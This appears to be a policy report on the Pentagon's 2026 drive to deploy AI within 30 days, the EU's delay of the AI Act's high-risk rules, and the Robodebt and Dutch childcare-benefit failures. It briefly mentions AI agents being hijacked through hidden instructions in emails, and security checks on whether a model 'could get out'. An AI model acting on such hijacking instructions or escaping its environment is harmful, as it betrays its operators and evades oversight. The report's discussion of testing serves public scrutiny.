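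Hegseth began with seven "pace-setting projects", which had six months to show their first users something that worked. They include GenAI.mil and Agent Network, which are both subject to the same instructions about speed. GenAI.mil is a website where military and civilian staff can use commercial chatbots. In Agent Network, teams develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

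He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people want from it, so he seems to accept systems that sometimes behave in ways people don't want. But he does not define the word, and in a Pentagon memorandum it could also mean agreement among offices.

Hegseth asserts that speed is worth the risk across the whole department, without estimating the value of a head start or the harm a failure could do. He is probably right about a tool that drafts job descriptions, because a bad draft wastes ten minutes of someone's time. But an agent that helps direct a strike could do far more damage, and that risk could easily outweigh the benefit of deploying it sooner.

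### What the Pentagon measures and what it can waive

Hegseth ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs the department's main AI programmes, to measure how fast each project deploys its systems and report the results monthly. The office also ranks a longer list of AI projects by "speed and impact". According to Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the speed measures would become benchmarks for programmes across the department. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.

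Hegseth sets no limit on error rates. Measuring a system's effect on missions could in principle capture its errors, but a programme manager can raise speed and usage without knowing how often the system is wrong. The only benchmark Hegseth orders for the models' answers is for "objectivity", by which he means truthful answers without ideological tuning.

Hegseth mentions testing mainly as one of the "blockers", along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in law and refer other obstacles to more senior officials. Some of these barriers are surely pointless, such as two offices demanding the same form. But he makes no exception for weapons tests, and the board's job is to remove barriers rather than work out which ones protect soldiers.

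The board's power could extend to the Pentagon's 2024 manual for testing AI. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes the manual's three stages: testing the model, then the larger system that contains it, then the whole system in operational use. Government testers must use data that the contractor did not train the model on. Because the manual is department policy, the board could presumably waive any part of it that a law does not also require.

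Hegseth also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid military uses that the law permits. Suppliers' restrictions can keep a model out of work for which it is not reliable enough, although they are not tests. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal district judge called these actions "illegal and baseless", according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). A second case was still before an appeals court in September.

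### Thirty days against three to six months

Hegseth wants the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and he makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The 30 days start when a company such as OpenAI or Google releases a model, regardless of what China is doing. So even in the Pentagon, rivalry with China is mainly a reason to have a deadline and has less to do with when it falls.

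Before software can run on a military network, an official has to accept its security risks and grant it an authorization to operate. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, writes that this routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. He cites no source for the figure, but even a two-month process would be too slow to meet the new rule.

The Pentagon could save time on some checks more safely than on others:

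| Check | How it could fit into 30 days |
|---|---|
| Security of servers, networks and user accounts | Reuse the approval of the platform that hosts the model |
| Compliance documents | Shorten the work by having software draft them |
| Resistance to attacks, such as hidden instructions | Shorten the work by running a standard set of attacks automatically |
| Accuracy on the department's own tasks | Reuse a saved set of test questions, if somebody has written one |
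| Trials with troops in realistic conditions | Hard to shorten; the board could drop those that no law requires |

Courtney suggests reusing GenAI.mil's platform approval when adding a new model, which is sensible because the model can run in the same secure environment as the old one. But the new model may give different answers or be easier to hijack, so somebody still has to test it. An approval also may not cover a new setting. The Army, for example, requires a separate assessment before software it has approved for its office network can run on devices in the field.

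The Pentagon is already trying to shorten the paperwork. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports a pilot in which AI agents automate parts of the authorization process. This could save a lot of writing time without weakening any test, provided someone who understands the system still reads the result.

The easiest check to drop is the one in which testers deliberately attack the model. Courtney notes that neither the manual nor Congress's latest defence act makes this a formal stage of model testing, so a hurried programme could skip it without asking for a waiver. He proposes making it compulsory and allowing more time to approve more dangerous systems. Chatbots would get an automated certification in 72 hours, and tools for logistics or intelligence analysis would get a 15-day review. Targeting systems and autonomous weapons would go through full testing, however long that took. The Pentagon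 could then meet the 30-day rule for most office software without rushing weapons testing.

The first additions to GenAI.mil took much longer than 30 days. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would join the site that month, and the Pentagon announced ChatGPT in February, but both arrived on 31 August. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a former defence official who calls the preparation "arduous". One defence agency builds a separate environment for a model while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The delay suggests that some security checks stayed in place despite the order to hurry. It does not show that the 30-day rule has failed, because installing a company's first model takes more work than updating it.

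### Fewer testers and more duties

The Pentagon had also cut staff at its main independent testing office. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said in the order that a review had found redundant functions.

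Halving the office left fewer people outside the programmes to question a test plan or a flattering result, though it did not halve the amount of testing, because the services carry out most operational tests themselves. The office had also issued the 2024 manual on testing AI.

Testing was weak even before the cuts. In 2019, an independent RAND assessment ordered by Congress found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI applications performed well and safely (cited in Scharre, 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*).

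Congress has since added duties. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum, requires the Pentagon to produce:

- a policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats such as tampering, data leaks and hidden instructions
- a framework of security standards for AI, which Congress expects contractors to follow eventually
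- a team to assess AI models by June 2026, and common standards for their performance, testing, security and ethical use by June 2027
- "sandboxes", where staff can try AI away from live systems
- cybersecurity training that covers AI, within a year

The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties, because they are law. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the June 2026 deadlines. Even if it did, the common testing standards are not due until almost a year after the first demonstrations of Hegseth's projects. Until then, each service decides how much evidence is enough, and none has to accept another's results. Courtney concludes that the standards will arrive too late for the projects already under way.

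### How many people use GenAI.mil?

Usage is one of the measures that will decide funding, and officials have not reported it consistently.

| Date (2026) | Figure | What officials said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | 1 million | Unique users since the launch in December |
| April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| Around June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| 23 June | 1.6 million | Personnel who "have used" the site |
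| 31 August | 1.7 million | Unique users since launch |
| 23 September | About 2 million | Users in one week |

The claim about daily use comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* reports him saying that 1.5 million people use AI every day, although the headline refers only to use of the site. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* then reported 1.5 million "daily users". But on 23 June CDAO (2026) put the number of people who had ever used the site at just over 1.6 million. If both figures were right, nearly everyone who had ever used GenAI.mil would be using it every day. Michael more likely gave the total number of users and called it daily use.

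The September figure is also hard to reconcile with an earlier total. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said that up to 2 million people a week were using the site, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, while Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, puts the number above 2 million. About three weeks earlier, ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* had reported just over 1.7 million total users since launch. For both figures to be right, about 300,000 new users would have had to join, and everyone who had ever tried the site would have had to return in the same week. The site had just added ChatGPT and Grok, which may have attracted many people, but it is hard to believe that every earlier user came back.

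None of these figures measures accuracy. At the launch, the Department of War claimed that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk that the chatbot makes things up. About six months later, The Next Web reported that the Pentagon had not disclosed any error rates or internal assessment of quality.

The number of agents is no more informative. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* quotes Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, as saying that staff built 100,000 in two weeks. Many may be little more than chatbots with saved instructions. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil who complains that he cannot build agents or connect the site to his inbox. If his experience is typical, most of these agents can do only limited harm for now, because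 they don't receive emails that an attacker could use to hijack them.

Glassman also gave reasons for the growth that have little to do with China. The department had lost "really, really good people" through its resignation programme, the war with Iran had added work, and staff were under pressure to use the new tools. When a short-handed team owed Congress a report, he told it to use GenAI.mil and do its best, and the team called the result its best report in five years.

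Michael says that AI can cut the work on such a report from 200 hours to five. People probably spent some of those 195 hours on tedious formatting, but they spent others reading the sources and noticing mistakes. An office that saves all of that time also does much less checking, even if no one chose to cut it.

### Office work and targeting

GenAI.mil handles unclassified work such as budgets and travel forms, and Nextgov reports that Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not want its models used in combat. Military planners use a separate system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help conduct strikes. Fudan University relays a Breaking Defense report in which Stanley said that American forces used Maven during the war with Iran, in strikes involving 13,000 targets over 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

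Michael says that people still draw up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps them decide when to strike by taking account of the weather and the positions of American and allied forces. AI used for timing needs the same careful testing as AI used for target selection, because a mistake about where allied troops are could get them killed, and the timing of a strike affects how many civilians are nearby.

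The platforms are also more separate than the companies' models. By September the Pentagon had moved all of Maven's work from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers. The same suppliers provide models for GenAI.mil, where a wrong answer usually means a flawed document. Michael told reporters that troops liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster", according to Vincent. He did not say whether they made fewer mistakes.

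Michael argues reasonably for using several suppliers, because a military that depends on one company is stuck if that company falls behind. But each time the model changes, it is again uncertain how the whole system will behave. A planner who has learned over months where Claude tends to go wrong doesn't know where its replacement will.

### Is use in the field a kind of testing?

Hegseth's alternative to long testing is "continuous field experimentation", in which troops get a system early, report problems within days and receive frequent updates. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Captain Ryan Hetrick describes building an AI agent in a tent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. The agent cut a cyber operations task from 100 hours to 15.

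This defence has merit. Soldiers know which parts of a job matter and will try things that no laboratory tester thought of. Some faults also appear only in use, as Gans argued about AI harms in general. For office tools, early use with good feedback is probably better than a long test on artificial questions.

Small trials work less well for finding rare failures than common ones. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 uses. A unit that tries it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such mistake, and may honestly report that the system works. If 1.7 million people then use it once each, it will make about 1,700 serious mistakes.

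Users also report only the faults they notice. A soldier can see that a summary is badly written, but not that it leaves out a warning in a document he never opened. Saving 85 hours is a good result, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent was wrong. In combat, the first sign of a fault may be a death. Peacetime use also can't show how a system copes with an enemy trying to deceive it, unless testers play the enemy. Hegseth did tell the CDAO to set criteria for "robust experimentation". If these require units to record errors and give someone the power to stop a trial, field use could become a proper test.

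### Fear of a race without an arms race

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, but that the fear of one could still make AI less safe. Under the definition he used, an arms race occurs when rivalry drives two or more countries to raise military spending by more than 10 per cent a year. American defence spending on AI research was then about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget.

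That estimate is badly out of date. The Next Web reports a request of $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027, compared with $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy the year before. The two figures may not cover the same things, and one country's request does not prove there is an arms race. But the small size of military AI budgets is no longer a good reason to dismiss the possibility of one.

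Scharre argues that, regardless of budgets, commanders may accept risks they would otherwise refuse if they believe a rival will field a system first. His best example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition contributed to a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could.

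The Osprey shows that a deadline can cut testing, but that deadline came from the budget, not from a rival. In his memorandum, Hegseth, as defence secretary, cites competition with adversaries as a reason to accept more risk and calls testing a blocker. The memorandum does not identify a test that a programme skipped as a result, and the months of security work on ChatGPT are evidence against competition having that effect.

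Slow approval doesn't guarantee careful testing, either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. An AI model could likewise spend six months waiting for security approval without anyone measuring how often it gives wrong answers.

American officials tend to assume that their rivals are less careful. Scharre quotes a national commission on AI that in 2021 expected Russia and China to test systems less rigorously than the United States before fielding them. This was a forecast, not evidence of what China's army does, and Chinese planners could now cite Hegseth's memorandum to make the same forecast about the United States. Scharre advised governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", a phrase Hegseth uses in his memorandum, because it could encourage other countries to take shortcuts.

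## Why did the European Union postpone its rules for high-risk AI?

A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU's main safety duties for civilian AI, six days before many of them were due to start. The duties are part of the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Companies now have until December 2027 to meet them for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a European army that copied the Pentagon's push to deploy AI quickly.

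### What the Act requires

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields such as hiring, education and border control. AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. A supplier can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares files for a person to assess. The supplier must document this argument before selling the system, and cannot make it for a system that profiles people.

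Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's edition of the amended Act, sets out the duties. The supplier of a high-risk system must:

- identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and keep reviewing them
- test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance
- use data that are relevant, representative enough and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias
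- write technical documentation, keep it for ten years, and make the system log its own operation
- tell customers how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate
- design the system so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, reliability and security against attack

The organisation that uses the system has duties too. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and suspend the system if it seems dangerous. It must keep the logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives about the system. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most Annex III systems.

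These duties resemble the minimum practices that OMB set for American agencies, but they also apply to private companies and require suppliers to test a system before selling it.

The Act does not set a minimum accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details by writing harmonised standards. A standard might set out how to measure whether a hiring system wrongly rejects more women than men. If a supplier follows the standard, regulators presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the supplier has to choose its own method and hope that the regulator accepts it.

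### From the Draghi report to the amending law

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known case for lighter rules. In a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, he warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in new technologies, and that complicated digital rules were holding its companies back. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the AI Act. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in September Draghi called again for a pause, this time specifically in the high-risk rules.

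On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that the high-risk rules would have started once standards and other support were available, and no more than 16 months late. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring suppliers to register systems that they considered exempt from the high-risk rules.

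The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, changed both points. Under their May 2026 deal, the rules start on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready, and suppliers still have to register the systems they consider exempt. The negotiators restored a "strict necessity" test for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. They also banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council formally adopted the law in June, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

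| High-risk systems | Examples | Old start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, courts | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety laws, and their safety components | Medical devices, toys, lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The lawmakers also moved industrial machinery out of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028. They weakened another duty, which had required companies since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Companies must now take steps to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

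### Missing standards or competitive pressure?

The official reasons for the delay are practical. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that standards, guidance and the national authorities all came late, which together risked making compliance much more expensive.

There is good evidence for this. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, describes delays to the standards and to the appointment of authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) reports the same problems and says the need for a delay is widely acknowledged. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members benefit from a delay, so its support proves little by itself. But the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich also considered the August 2026 date practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

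The Commission was partly to blame for the delay. It was supposed to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that these were still a draft when the amending law appeared in late July. A company unsure whether its system was high-risk would therefore not have had a final answer a week before the rules were originally due to apply.

"Practically impossible" is still an overstatement for some systems. Outside bodies currently help check compliance for only certain biometric uses in Annex III. A supplier of hiring software checks its own compliance, so it did not have to wait for governments to appoint assessors. The standards are also optional, since a supplier can document another way of meeting the requirements. A careful company could have complied in August 2026, but doing so would have cost more, and a regulator might later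 have rejected its methods.

Competitive pressure shows in how the European Commission presented the change. Its *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) begins with the Commission's commitment to strengthening European competitiveness and reducing regulatory burdens. The Commission also hopes to make the EU a global leader in AI and to pursue an "AI-first approach safely", which echoes its Apply AI strategy of the month before. But it named no rival country in its stated reasons, and it did not set the dates by what China or the United States was doing. By the tests applied earlier to national plans, this is weak evidence of an adoption race.

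Foreign pressure may also have contributed. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites media reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules and that Washington had raised concerns. A government may loosen its rules because a trading partner presses it to, even if it doesn't fear falling behind.

The original proposal supports the practical explanation, because the Commission offered to start the rules sooner if the standards arrived sooner. It would have had little reason to offer this if it only wanted to relieve companies for as long as possible. However, the standards were already behind schedule in July 2025, when the Commission rejected a pause, so their absence does not fully explain why it changed its mind by November. It may have hoped in July that they would still arrive in time, or it may have given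 in to repeated appeals.

Missing standards also cannot explain everything in the final law. Lawmakers gave companies with up to 750 employees some of the relief that the Act had reserved for smaller ones, and this relief will continue after the standards are ready. Most likely, missing standards and authorities made the August 2026 date hard to keep, and concern about competitiveness encouraged lawmakers to ease other rules while they were changing the date.

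### A hiring system first sold in October 2026

Suppose a software company first sells a CV-screening system in October 2026, and a supermarket chain buys it. The system scores applicants by comparing them with the chain's past hires. A woman who took four years off work to care for her children applies and scores low because few of those hires had a similar gap.

Under the old timetable, all the high-risk duties would have applied before the sale. The supplier could hardly have claimed an exemption, because scoring people on their likely performance at work is profiling. The supplier would have had to look for this kind of bias, test the system, and tell the chain how accurate it was. The chain would have needed a trained recruiter with the authority to overrule the score, and would have had to tell the woman that AI was helping to decide on her application.

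None of these duties will apply before 2 December 2027, and for this system they may never apply. Article 111(2) of the Act exempts a high-risk system from the high-risk rules if the supplier sold the first unit of that type and model before the start date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. The company could therefore sell the same system to another supermarket in 2030 without having carried out the tests. The exemption also covers employers who use the system.

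This rule was in the original Act, but it would have exempted only systems sold before August 2026. The delay extends the exemption to products sold in the following 16 months, including this one. It also gives the supplier a reason to avoid major improvements. Redesigning the scoring to treat career breaks fairly might bring the whole system under the Act, while the supplier could keep selling the unfair version as it is. That depends on what regulators count as a "significant" change. Replacing the underlying AI model would probably qualify, but changing the colour of a button would not.

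Systems intended for use by public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. If the woman had applied to a city council that used a system designed for public employers, the system would have had to comply, but not until almost four years after the sale.

Other laws protect her in the meantime. The AI Act leaves EU data protection law in place, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). EU discrimination law also forbids employers from disadvantaging applicants because of sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. This includes indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Penalising career breaks could qualify, since more women than men take them to care for children.

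| Protection for the applicant | AI Act duty that now waits | What other EU law already requires |
|---|---|---|
| A check for bias | The supplier checks its data and tests the system before sale | The employer must not discriminate, but the supplier has no specific duty to test first |
| A human decision | The employer appoints a trained person who can overrule the system | The GDPR restricts important decisions made solely by a machine, with exceptions |
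| Knowing about the AI | The employer tells applicants that a high-risk system is in use | The employer tells applicants how it uses their data, and about decisions made solely by a machine |
| Evidence for a complaint | The employer keeps the system's logs for at least six months | The applicant can request her personal data, but no rule specifically requires such logs |

These protections rely heavily on the applicant. In a discrimination case, she must present facts that suggest discrimination before the employer has to disprove it, and she will seldom know how the system scored anyone else. The GDPR does require an employer to assess the risks to people's rights before it uses their data in ways likely to endanger those rights. But that duty falls on the supermarket, which may not know how the system works, and not on the company that built it. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions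 may also fail to help her if a recruiter reviewed her score before rejecting her.

The AI Act allows member states to pass laws that are more favourable to workers. The amending law also made it easier to look for bias. Suppliers, and now employers as well, may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose under strict conditions. The supplier of the CV system may therefore legally use such data to check whether the system disadvantages an ethnic minority, more than a year before the Act would require suppliers of new systems to check for bias.

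### The critics and the Commission's reply

Critics of the delay focus on these permanent exemptions. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gives hiring software as an example of a system that could remain outside it indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the exemption a "loophole" and warns that it rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems, which carry the most obligations, before the start date.

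Suppliers might rush out hiring or credit systems to beat the December 2027 deadline, which could reduce testing in the same way as a race against a foreign rival. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and a buyer that cares about its reputation may insist on a system that meets the new rules anyway.

Soares also reports an analysis by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69 per cent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. These shares measure access to officials and don't establish whose arguments decided the outcome.

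The Commission says it postponed the rules without weakening them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the delay was "not about backing down" and that companies needed the standards and guidelines before the duties applied. In its proposal, the Commission described the amendments as technical and expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it saw no alternatives worth comparing. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, rejected that reasoning and accused the Commission of using a procedure meant for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes.

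Virkkunen's defence is fair for a system first sold in 2028, whose supplier will face nearly the same duties as before. It doesn't work for the CV system sold in October 2026, because the delay can amount to an exemption for that system. The EU also had an obvious alternative to assess, which was to postpone the duties and then apply them to every system still in use or on sale. The same amending law does this for the duty to mark generated text, images or sound as artificial. Companies whose generating tools were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply, even if they change nothing else about the tools.

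Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the law from the opposite side to AK Europa. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. She argues that the talk of competitiveness suggested the EU had listened to Draghi, when it had only given itself more time. AK Europa and Raposo disagree about how much the law changed. It changed a great deal for the makers of systems sold during the delay, but much less for a company planning a new product for 2029.

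### Were the rules slowing adoption?

The high-risk duties had never applied, so they cannot have slowed European adoption directly. Companies may still have held back because they expected the duties or could not tell what they would require. The Commission heard such concerns in its consultations, which drew 718 responses in spring 2025 and 513 in the autumn, along with 106 from small and medium-sized companies. It concluded that the missing standards and authorities could raise costs and slow innovation. But people often choose to answer a consultation because a rule bothers them, so their answers cannot show how many organisations decided against an AI system because of the Act.

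The Commission's main estimate is that its amendments could save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, which is less than one euro per person in the EU. The burden on a small software company could still be heavy, but a total this small is not evidence that these costs kept AI out of European workplaces.

Overall adoption figures don't separate uses that the Act treats as high-risk from uses it mostly leaves alone, so better evidence would compare the two. If European companies had adopted hiring software unusually slowly but translation software at the same pace as companies elsewhere, the Act would be a plausible cause of the difference.

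### The position in December 2026

Much of the Act applies despite the delay. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' summary from 20 November, lists bans in force since February 2025, including one on most uses of emotion recognition at work. Companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, have had their own duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The new bans on sexual images take effect on 2 December 2026. The amending law also lets the Commission's AI Office inspect companies and impose daily penalties when it supervises systems built on general-purpose models.

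Lawyers now advise companies to treat the high-risk dates as final, because the rules will now take effect whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission still has guidance to finish, including advice due by August 2027 on combining the Act with product safety laws. It proposed the delay in November 2025, about eight and a half months before the rules were due to start. The equivalent point before the new start date is March 2027. If the standards are still missing then, companies will have good reason to ask for another delay.

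## What went wrong when governments rushed earlier automated decision systems?

The duties that the EU postponed are meant to prevent the kind of harm that Australia, the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan did to benefit claimants in the 2010s. All three governments used software to find people who might have been overpaid, and each wrongly accused at least tens of thousands. None of the systems was a language model, and none of the governments was racing another country. But investigators have had years to work out what happened with these systems, unlike the chatbots that governments installed in 2025 and 2026.

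### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover money from welfare recipients. The department compared the income people had declared while on benefits with what their employers had told the tax office. It found 866,857 possible overpayments for the three financial years from 2010–11, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which reproduces parts of the official inquiry.

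A mismatch with the tax office's figures did not prove an overpayment, because those figures covered longer periods, while Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches and could ask the employer for details. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch online, sometimes for wages from five years earlier. If they did not respond or could not explain it, the department divided the total pay reported by the employer evenly among the fortnights. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10 per cent penalty.

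Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and that claimants can earn A$200 before losing any of it and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
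|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit that the average would allow | A$100 | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$400 |

She received what she was entitled to and owes nothing. The department would still ask her for A$5,200 (13 × A$400), or A$5,720 with the penalty. By the same logic, she could have claimed A$100 a fortnight while she was working, but the department would not credit her for that because she never applied.

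Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also work for this woman if her employer reported the correct dates of her job, since the department often averaged over the period the employer gave. It fails for people whose hours change from week to week. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, adds that it works badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

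The department knew before it started that averaging was unreliable. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure counts differences of any size, but it was reason enough not to treat an average as proof. In a pilot with 2,600 people in May and June 2015, about 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. If that happened nationally, most debts would be based on averages. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but it never went to her, although she may have heard the results orally. Between 2017 and 2020 the department used averaging for roughly 52 to 66 per cent of debts, close to what the pilot had suggested.

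Many people warned the Department of Human Services. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised that debts based on averaging might not comply with that law. Human Services responded by removing references to averaging from its proposal. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed".

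Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers about problems with the scheme in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was not enough evidence for a debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed the rule. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme that year, officials withheld the 2014 legal advice. The department also decided not to take delivery of a critical report it had ordered from the consultancy PwC.

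Court cases ended the scheme. The government tried to settle the first cases without a ruling on averaging, but by October 2019 its lawyers were advising that it had no arguable defence. It stopped raising debts based solely on averages in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning, and closed the scheme in June 2020.

By then the government had unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* (2023). It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debts, and was confident that these were not the only such deaths.

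The government budgeted for A$4.77 billion in savings from Robodebt. It saved about A$406 million but spent A$971 million running and unwinding the scheme, a net loss of A$565 million. More than half of the people paid under the first settlement got less than A$300 in compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government offered another A$475 million, according to the technology news site iTnews.

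### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office used a statistical model to flag childcare benefit applications as suspicious. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications and used a few dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had a second nationality.

*Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (DutchNews, 2021) reports that the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. Some parents went to court, which should have warned the government that something was wrong, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the tax office's position.

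An ordinary accuracy test might not have caught the discrimination. If officials had examined dual nationals more closely in the past, they would have found more mistakes in those applications, and the model would have learned to rate such applications as more likely to contain mistakes. It could then have done well on a test that used the same officials' decisions as the right answers. A better test would have been to change only the nationality on an application and see whether the score changed.

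According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the tax office should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities by January 2014. It still had records for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch data protection authority called this unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The authority had too few staff to finish its investigation promptly, and did not issue its €2.75 million fine against the government until December 2021.

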